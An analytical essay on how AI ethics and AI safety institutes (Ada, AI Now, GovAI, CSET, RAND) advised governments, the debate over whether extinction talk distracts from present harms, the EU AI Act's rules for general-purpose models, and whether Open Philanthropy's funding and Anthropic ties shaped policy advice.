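Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI began with a donation from Stephen A. Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, and launched in February 2021, the year GovAI left the university. The Faculty of Philosophy's *Institute for Ethics in AI* lists human rights and democracy as the institute's main themes. But the institute's own *About the Institute* also includes safety and governance in its mission, so the word "ethics" in a name doesn't imply hostility to GovAI's concerns. Of the four, this philosophy institute was the furthest from writing rules for officials.

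### What they had ready

Ada had done a lot of work on biometric technology, such as facial recognition. By Kind's account, it had brought together 50 members of the public for more than 300 hours of discussion about which uses were acceptable, and had published policy recommendations alongside an independent legal review by the barrister Matthew Ryder. It had also studied the recommendation systems that public bodies use. However, Kind didn't mention language models in her plans for 2023, which she published three weeks after ChatGPT came out. Ada was ready for general questions about AI but had not prepared for chatbots.

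AI Now proposed in 2018 that public agencies assess an algorithm's effects before using it. The AI Now Institute page on the Digital Government Hub, an online library for people who work on public services, lists a later study of how such policies worked for the officials who carried them out, along with a report on AI and disability.

The best-known early warning about large language models was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It covered the harm such models would do in ordinary use, whereas CSET's study of GPT-3, published the same spring, covered what a propagandist could do with one. *Stochastic Parrots* warned that training would use a great deal of energy, that only rich companies could afford it, and that a model trained on unfiltered web text would repeat the prejudices in it. The paper called these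 models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without reference to their meaning.

The warnings about cost and bias in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" have held up well. But later models do work that is hard to explain as haphazard imitation, so the paper's comparison of language models to parrots has not held up as well. Some critics had relied on that comparison to dismiss the dangers of future AI.

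AI Now also had access to government. In November 2021 several of its members joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, to advise its chair, Lina Khan. This was close to the third level of uptake, borrowing staff, and it gave AI Now better access in Washington than GovAI had. According to *Confronting tech power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), OpenAI released ChatGPT during their last month at the FTC.

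### The case against talking about extinction

The complaint predated ChatGPT. In 2016, Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, and the lawyer Ryan Calo warned that misplaced fears could divert effort from AI's present effects. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, reported a similar worry from interviews with experts.

The pause letter of March 2023 cited *Stochastic Parrots* as evidence. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected in a reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but wrote that it ignored how AI companies were exploiting workers, taking data without permission and gathering power. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed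 campaign citing their research*.

The ethics institutes also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" helped the companies. A firm that warns its product might escape human control is also advertising how powerful the product is. And if people think of a chatbot as a mind, they blame the chatbot for its errors instead of the company that chose its training data and released it.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the White House's AI Bill of Rights, was worried about legislators' limited time. He told Politico for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that people felt Congress would give AI "one shot" before losing interest. His argument works even if extinction is a real possibility. If Congress passes a single AI law this decade, and that law requires safety tests only for models above a compute limit, a company that sells faulty hiring software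 gets no new duties. The people the software wrongly rejects have to wait for the next law.

The Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji objected to licensing, the likely remedy. She told Politico that it would entrench the existing monopolies, a risk that Anderljung and colleagues had also acknowledged. Her objection does not depend on whether talk of extinction is a distraction.

Kak and Myers West said little about extinction in AI Now's April report. They thought that both excitement and fear about large models made the technology look inevitable and drew energy "toward far-off hypotheticals". They focused on the power of the largest technology companies, which control the data and computing power that AI needs. They wanted stricter merger rules, limits on collecting data, and bans on some uses, such as software that claims to read employees' emotions. They also noted that consumer protection,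 privacy and discrimination laws already applied to chatbots, so governments did not have to start from scratch.

In October, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including AI Now, wrote to Rishi Sunak that the British AI summit had marginalised the people most affected by AI. Their examples included workers fired by an algorithm and people whom lenders had profiled by postcode (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). The signatories, who included trade unions and human rights groups, did not dismiss future risks, but wrote that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

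AI Now and Ada still had places at the summit, as did GovAI and CLTR, according to the UK government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Ada had been more cooperative throughout. Its staff had discussed the white paper on AI regulation at length with British officials, and they offered advice on the summit too.

### Where the two sides agreed

People from both sides signed a policy brief on the European Union's planned AI Act in the same month as AI Now's report. The brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), concerns AI that developers can adapt to many uses, such as the model behind ChatGPT. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now led the work with Gebru, Alex Hanna of DAIR and others, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

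The European Commission's 2021 draft placed most duties on AI systems with high-risk uses. A bank that used a language model to judge loan applicants would have faced strict rules, but the company that trained the model would have faced almost none. The brief argued that the bank could not see the training data or repair the model. EU governments proposed some duties for developers in late 2022, but a developer could avoid them by prohibiting high-risk uses in the model's instructions. The brief compared such prohibitions to privacy notices, which few people read and which protect companies more than users.

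Six GovAI staff signed, including Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim, as did Jess Whittlestone of CLTR and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement the following month. Gebru signed the same document, a few weeks after she and her co-authors had criticized the pause letter as fearmongering. Nobody signed on behalf of Ada or CSET.

Even the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, wanted much the same thing from the EU. Its *AI Act Trilogues* (2023) recommends that the Act treat foundation models and generative AI as general-purpose systems. The strongest opposition came from industry. In September 2022 BSA, a trade association for software companies, and nine other industry groups argued that including general-purpose AI would defeat the Act's purpose of regulating only high-risk uses.

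AI Now also used the other side's research. Kak and Myers West used Heim's estimate that Google's PaLM model cost $20 million to train, and they cited CSET's *AI and Compute* on whether such costs would fall. AI Now needed the same figures to work out who could compete with Google as GovAI's staff needed to work out who could build a dangerous model.

There was broad agreement on liability. DAIR wanted the companies that build models to be responsible for what the models produce, Seger and colleagues listed liability among the ways to enforce safety, and Dewey Murdick of CSET wanted to rethink liability for all software.

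Audits were more divisive. GovAI's survey found almost unanimous support for them, and Murdick recommended them to Congress. The AI Now Institute objected that audits put the main burden on the people with the fewest resources, while companies shape the methods. Kak and Myers West gave the example of a facial recognition law in Washington state. Campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology, but the state passed a weaker bill, supported by Microsoft, that called for audits and consultation.

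AI Now had promoted assessments in 2018, so this was partly a change of mind after seeing what companies did with the idea. Ada did not go as far. In 2022 it designed an impact assessment for researchers seeking to use the National Health Service's medical images. AI Now and GovAI also disagreed less than it seemed, because Shevlane and colleagues feared that companies would train models to pass tests, much as AI Now feared a "superficial checkbox exercise".

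### Replies to the complaint

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* answers that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reply to people whose only objection is that extinction is speculative. It doesn't answer Venkatasubramanian, who also asked how likely the danger was and what Congress would leave undone while dealing with it.

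*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks more carefully at the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For example, critics say this talk increased hype and investment, but the paper responds that ChatGPT may have caused the investment and the fear separately, and that more investment need not draw attention away from those harms. It concedes that distraction is possible when speakers discuss only future systems and play down current problems, or when executives resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

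Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that licensing rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller firms alone. *Frontier AI Regulation* makes a similar argument, but both replies offer little to a start-up that wants to build such models itself. AI Now's proposals have the same problem, because Kak and Myers West wanted companies to show that a product was fit for release, as makers of food and medicine must. AI Now's better answer is that it also wanted to use competition law to reduce Google's power directly, a subject the frontier papers covered much less.

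### Testing for distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of whether such distraction occurs. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were or how much they would matter.

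If extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The figures measure the effect of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of them were true, about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the researchers adjusted for this. After the adjustment, only the increase of 0.18 is clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis.

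The drop of 0.42 is the best evidence in its favour, but it narrowly missed significance after adjustment (*p* = 0.051) and did not recur in the third study. The third study was not an exact replication of the second, though, because it had no British participants. Participants generally thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

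Supporters and researchers have interpreted the result differently. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the claim that existential risk distracts people "simply is not true". Hoes more carefully told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Her caution is justified, because a participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a committee has limited time. If it has 20 days for hearings and uses five on extinction, it has 15 left for everything else, unless its members are alarmed enough to add more. Five headlines are also a weak substitute for months of news coverage and private meetings with company heads. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open how institutions set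 agendas, spend money and choose experts.

Public opinion may also be a poor guide to what ministers act on. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, extinction was unlikely to displace these subjects in public debate. But Sunak organised a summit around frontier AI without much public demand for one.

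The evidence about institutions is mixed. Three of the four sessions on risks at Bletchley concerned misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and only one dealt with AI's effects on society. In the Senate, only one of the nine Insight Forums was mainly about doomsday, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Biden's order covered both kinds of risk at length. Congress never used its "one shot" at legislation, so it is unclear which kind of risk a law would have prioritized.

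Funding for work on present harms also continued. Ford gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase of about 65% in the annual amount. Foundations may take longer than a few months to change direction, so this rules out only a sudden loss of support.

### The EU AI Act

Ada had an office in Brussels from 2021. In her 2022 review, Kind claimed that the European Parliament's latest text of the AI Act reflected some of Ada's recommendations. She cited new provisions for updating the list of high-risk uses and a duty for the Commission to consult groups affected by AI. Her claim is more specific than GovAI's claims about its British memos, but it is Ada's own account, and the Parliament had not yet adopted the draft.

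EU negotiators reached a deal on general-purpose models in December 2023, after the French, German and Italian governments had tried to replace binding rules with self-regulation. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Governing General Purpose AI* notes that the AI Act regulates these models directly.

| What the brief asked for | The final Act |
| --- | --- |
| A definition that goes beyond chatbots | A broad definition, though the Commission's guidance focuses on large models that generate text, speech, images or video |
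| Attention to risks in the model itself | Duties for developers, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Rules for development as well as use | Developers must document how they trained and tested a model and publish a summary of its training data |
| No escape by legal disclaimer | No general escape, but a disclaimer can still free a supplier from helping a customer who turns its system into a high-risk product |
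| No narrow tests, and wide consultation | Tests for the most capable models, and a code of practice that the Commission drew up with nearly 1,000 participants |

The match is good, but the brief deserves only part of the credit. EU governments had agreed to include general-purpose AI months before the brief came out, and according to the brief, the Parliament was already considering duties for developers. At most, the brief strengthened the case against the disclaimer. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* counted 57 institutions and individuals who joined its authors, which may have helped show lawmakers that researchers with very different fears wanted the same rules.

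The Act also contains much of what was proposed in the frontier AI papers. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the code of practice. European lawmakers required both documentation from every developer, which is closer to what DAIR and AI Now had asked for, and tests of the largest models, which are closer to GovAI's proposals.

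### London and the American agencies

Vice-President Kamala Harris took up the ethics institutes' argument in a speech in London on 1 November, the first day of the summit. She asked whether it isn't existential for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She announced draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI and a promise by ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, to give more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. She also announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute, so she was adding present harms to an agenda that still included frontier risks.

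Britain's House of Lords took a similar view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords thought fears of apocalypse were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, though they would not rule out a catastrophe.

The White House budget office completed the agency rules in March 2024. An agency that used AI to make decisions affecting people's rights had to assess its effects, test it in realistic conditions and look for discrimination, or stop using it. AI Now's 2018 proposal had similar aims, and its former director of policy research, Rashida Richardson, had worked at the White House science office while it prepared the AI Bill of Rights. But Canada had required its government departments to assess such systems since 2019, so American officials had other models to copy. AI Now probably influenced the rules through its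 people and early work, but the rules contain no distinctive detail that proves officials adopted its text.

These rules lasted better than the reporting requirement that RAND probably designed. The Trump administration replaced them in April 2025 but kept impact assessments, testing and human oversight for "high-impact" uses.

In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. AI Now favoured bans of this kind, but its staff had left the commission a year earlier, and no public evidence connects them with the decision. Kak has since become more doubtful about relying on officials. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry AI activists rethink their strategy*, she says that government policy won't bring about change unless people build power from below.

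## Whether the money steered the advice

Several of the researchers who thought extinction was getting too much attention also complained about the funding. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the advice that American officials heard on advanced AI, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, a company that new rules would affect. Politico, Senator Ted Cruz and the Washington Examiner have argued that this money shaped policy. They were right about most of the payments, but it is harder to establish what the payments changed.

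### What would show influence

A donor could control an institute by telling its researchers what to conclude. Proof of that would be an instruction, a draft the donor had edited, or a grant that stopped after an unwelcome report. A donor can also influence policy without dictating anything.

| What the donor does | What would show an effect |
| --- | --- |
| Chooses whom to fund | Officials hear much more of the views the donor favours than they otherwise would |
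| Makes some subjects easier to study | Funded institutes publish more on those subjects than similar institutes with other donors |
| Pays for people close to decisions | An office changes its position or its draft because of a person the donor paid for |

An institute may truthfully say that it writes what it likes, but that leaves most of the question open, because money can also affect whose advice is heard. Suppose a researcher has warned about AI for ten years, and a donor who agrees with her pays for five assistants. She still gives the Senate her sincere opinion, but she is better prepared, and senators hear it more often than they would have without the grant.

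### Politico on the Horizon fellowships

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who worked most closely with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department, RAND and CSET.

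Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

Politico also described Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies, and more have appeared since:

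- In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.
- In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021, according to Fortune (2025).
- In 2021 Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic.
- By October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who had handled the CSET grant, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Jason Matheny of RAND had just joined the trust that helps to oversee the company.
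- In 2025 Anthropic hired Karnofsky, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

The tie to Anthropic matters more than the ties to OpenAI because Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic's profits. The grant to OpenAI bought no shares, and Altman's investment put money into Moskovitz's company, so neither gave Moskovitz a stake in OpenAI's profits.

### Cruz's letters and the Examiner's documents

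In July 2024, Cruz asked four agencies who was working for them on loan, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published his letter to the Commerce Department. Cruz reasoned that outsiders might have done some of the agencies' AI work, because the agencies had met the executive order's early deadlines after hiring only 150 people for it. He claimed that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, and that large AI companies were therefore shaping policy "from the inside".

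His letter relied on press reports, chiefly Politico's investigation and a New York Post article, so it is not independent evidence. The staff lists he asked for might have been.

In September he wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in the executive order, in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published. He pointed out that Matheny also sat on Horizon's board, and he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". That description is wrong, because Open Philanthropy spent a private fortune that came mainly from Facebook, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controlled it.

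In November, Cruz asked the Justice Department whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). He noted that GovAI had lobbied in Washington and was holding a conference in San Francisco with the British AI Safety Institute. GovAI told reporters that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. A joint conference is poor evidence that the British government directs GovAI, whose largest funder is American. Cruz's letter also complained that a NIST draft on the misuse of powerful models cited GovAI several times, which is a better sign of official interest in GovAI's work than its membership of a consortium of about 200.

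The Washington Examiner's April 2026 charge concerned export controls. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic at about the time Matheny and Ben Buchanan moved from CSET to the White House. Buchanan helped restrict chip sales to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such restrictions.

The dates make this a weak case for a financial motive. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn wrote most of CSET's chip papers in 2019 and 2020, before Anthropic existed. The Washington Examiner conceded that links to CSET do not show that donors dictated anyone's opinions, and that donors often support people who already agree with them.

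### What the donor and the institutes replied

Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy told Politico that it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the donor or its grantees. He said that many grantees did not share Open Philanthropy's concern about catastrophe, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy.

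Tessa Baker said that CSET had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its results and that Matheny had no financial interest in his seat on Anthropic's trust. CNAS replied that it takes no institutional positions on policy. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had worked his whole career to ensure that the United States, and not China, leads the world in AI. His answer counts against the idea that he spoke for Open Philanthropy, which had funded CSET partly because it thought officials cared too much about technological leadership.

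Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also welcomed ideological diversity there, so the document did not set a test of belief, but it does show that the donor's interests influenced how the programme described the people it wanted. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

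Horizon has placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic offices in Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows. Even the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz led the Republicans, had a Horizon fellow and then hired that person full-time. These placements make a partisan motive unlikely. They are weaker evidence against influence over AI policy, because a donor who cares about one subject would want to reach both parties.

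Levine argued that rules on frontier models would mainly burden the richest companies. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year. That would be about 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at $1.3 billion a year in October 2023, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Levine was right about start-ups whose models fall below the limit, since they would pay nothing. But his critics were right about small companies that want to train frontier models, since a rival with revenue of $50 million would pay 10% of it.

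### Advice that Anthropic or the donor might not have wanted

The companies' positions are a better guide to their interests than this kind of arithmetic. Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company in Moskovitz's portfolio, opposed licensing, while at two grantees, Matheny and Jeff Alstott of RAND and Paul Scharre of CNAS supported it. However, a company can oppose a rule in public and still expect to profit from it.

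CSET's advice was mixed too. Its researchers opposed a general chip embargo on China a year after Moskovitz's investment. Their successors defended strict controls in 2025 and 2026, which matched Anthropic's position but were already government policy. The outside audits and mandatory harm reports that Dewey Murdick recommended to Congress would cost Anthropic money. Murdick also disputed Alstott's warning about biological attacks a few months after Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million for biosecurity research, which suggests that the donor wasn't coordinating its witnesses.

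One CSET paper does fit the critics' case. In October 2023 Helen Toner and two colleagues compared how AI companies signal that they take safety seriously, and Anthropic came out much better than OpenAI. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and a month later she voted to remove Altman. The episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network protected OpenAI. Someone who suspects favouritism towards Anthropic could reasonably cite the paper, but a single favourable comparison is weak evidence of donor influence.

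### What CSET chose to study

If Open Philanthropy had closely steered CSET's choice of subjects, CSET would probably have written mostly about the dangers that worried the donor. In 2019 those were accidents and "emergent effects" such as arms races. Here are 19 of CSET's publications from 2019 to 2022, grouped by main subject.

| Main subject | Publications | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, compute and export controls | *The AI Triad*; *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*; *AI Chips*; *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*; *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*; *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*; *AI and Compute* | 7 |
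| Chinese AI | *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*; *Harnessed Lightning*; *Chokepoints*; *Silicon Twist*; *China's AI Workforce* | 5 |
| Attacks and misuse | *Hacking AI*; *Poison in the Well*; *Truth, Lies, and Automation*; a 2020 paper on automating cyberattacks | 4 |
| Accidents and safety research | *Key Concepts in AI Safety*; *AI Accidents*; *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* | 3 |

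Only three of the 19 CSET publications are mainly about accidents, while 12 are about chips or China. These 19 are a small part of CSET's output, chosen for their relevance to the 2023 debates, and a full count could look different.

The pattern is evidence against close steering, but it doesn't show that CSET ignored its donor. Open Philanthropy knew from the start that CSET planned to follow foreign technology, and a study of Chinese military AI can help prevent an arms race as well as encourage one. The donor's interests may also partly explain the three publications on accidents. Few security think tanks were explaining reward hacking to officials in 2021, and having a funder that thought the subject mattered made it easier to do so.

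Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 specifically for research on "potential risks from advanced AI". The donor chose the subject, so RAND could not spend that money on, for example, a study of facial recognition in schools, but it could reach its own conclusions.

### The sums beside corporate lobbying

As Lazzaro reported, the five largest technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta) together paid almost $69 million for federal lobbying in 2022. That total covers every subject, including tax, privacy and competition law. Companies' lobbying reports list the subjects but don't divide the money between them, so there is no exact figure for AI in 2022 or 2023.

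On the philanthropic side, CSET's grants averaged about $14.6 million a year, RAND's two 2023 grants came to $15.5 million, and Horizon's first cohort cost nearly $3 million. These total about $33 million, nearly half of what the five companies spent on all their lobbying. If a tenth of that lobbying money went to AI, the philanthropic total was almost five times what the companies spent lobbying on AI.

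The figures weaken one common defence of the donor, that its spending was trivial compared with the industry's. On AI policy in particular, the donor may well have spent more than the industry in 2023. But most of the think tank money paid for research that lobbyists would not do, such as a count of Chinese job advertisements, and some of it paid for work on biology. The companies also had their own research departments, trade associations and chief executives whom senators would readily meet.

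Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour weaker regulation, has raised more than $50 million, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group, but barred it from using the money to influence federal elections.

### Where Moskovitz's Anthropic shares went

In early 2025 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put the stake at $500 million and wrote that the vehicle would reinvest the returns. The Examiner reported that they moved the shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Moskovitz has since said that all their Anthropic shares are in their foundation and bring them "no personal benefit" (quoted in Protos, *Viral report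 alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*). Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), added that the shares did not go to Coefficient.

The transfer addresses the charge that Moskovitz might profit from the advice he paid for, but a conflict remains because the foundation that funds the grants now gains or loses with Anthropic. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the holding is at most 0.8% of the company. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At that price, 0.8% would be worth $12 billion, about three times everything the couple had given away by November 2025. A law that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth could cost the foundation up to $1.2 billion.

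Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose close relationships that could create a conflict. This helps when a programme officer's friend applies for money, but less when the conflict lies in the source of the money, and that source may grow. Coefficient is "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and likely to handle much of what they and their staff give away, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Its chief executive told Semafor that you don't necessarily want AI companies regulating themselves. An institute whose funding depends on Anthropic's success may find this harder to say than one whose funding depended on Facebook's.

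### What the record supports

The funders' best-documented influence was their choice of whom to fund. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it backed Matheny partly because he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies". It backed him again at RAND, where he and Alstott made the proposals that Biden's order most resembles. Without the money, they would have held the same views but had far fewer staff to turn them into limits and draft clauses.

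The donor also paid for people close to decisions, but it is only plausible that they affected those decisions. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow and proposed licences. Heinrich, Rounds and Young also had fellows, but in the plan they published with Schumer in May 2024, they asked for billions of dollars for AI research and did not propose licences. The donor's influence on what the think tanks studied is documented for RAND's earmarked grants and plausible for CSET's work on accidents.

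There is no good evidence that Open Philanthropy dictated a finding, or that any institute shaped its advice to make Anthropic's shares more valuable. Nobody has produced an instruction, an edited draft or a cancelled grant. But such records would be private, and the people at the institutes who say none exist depend on the money.
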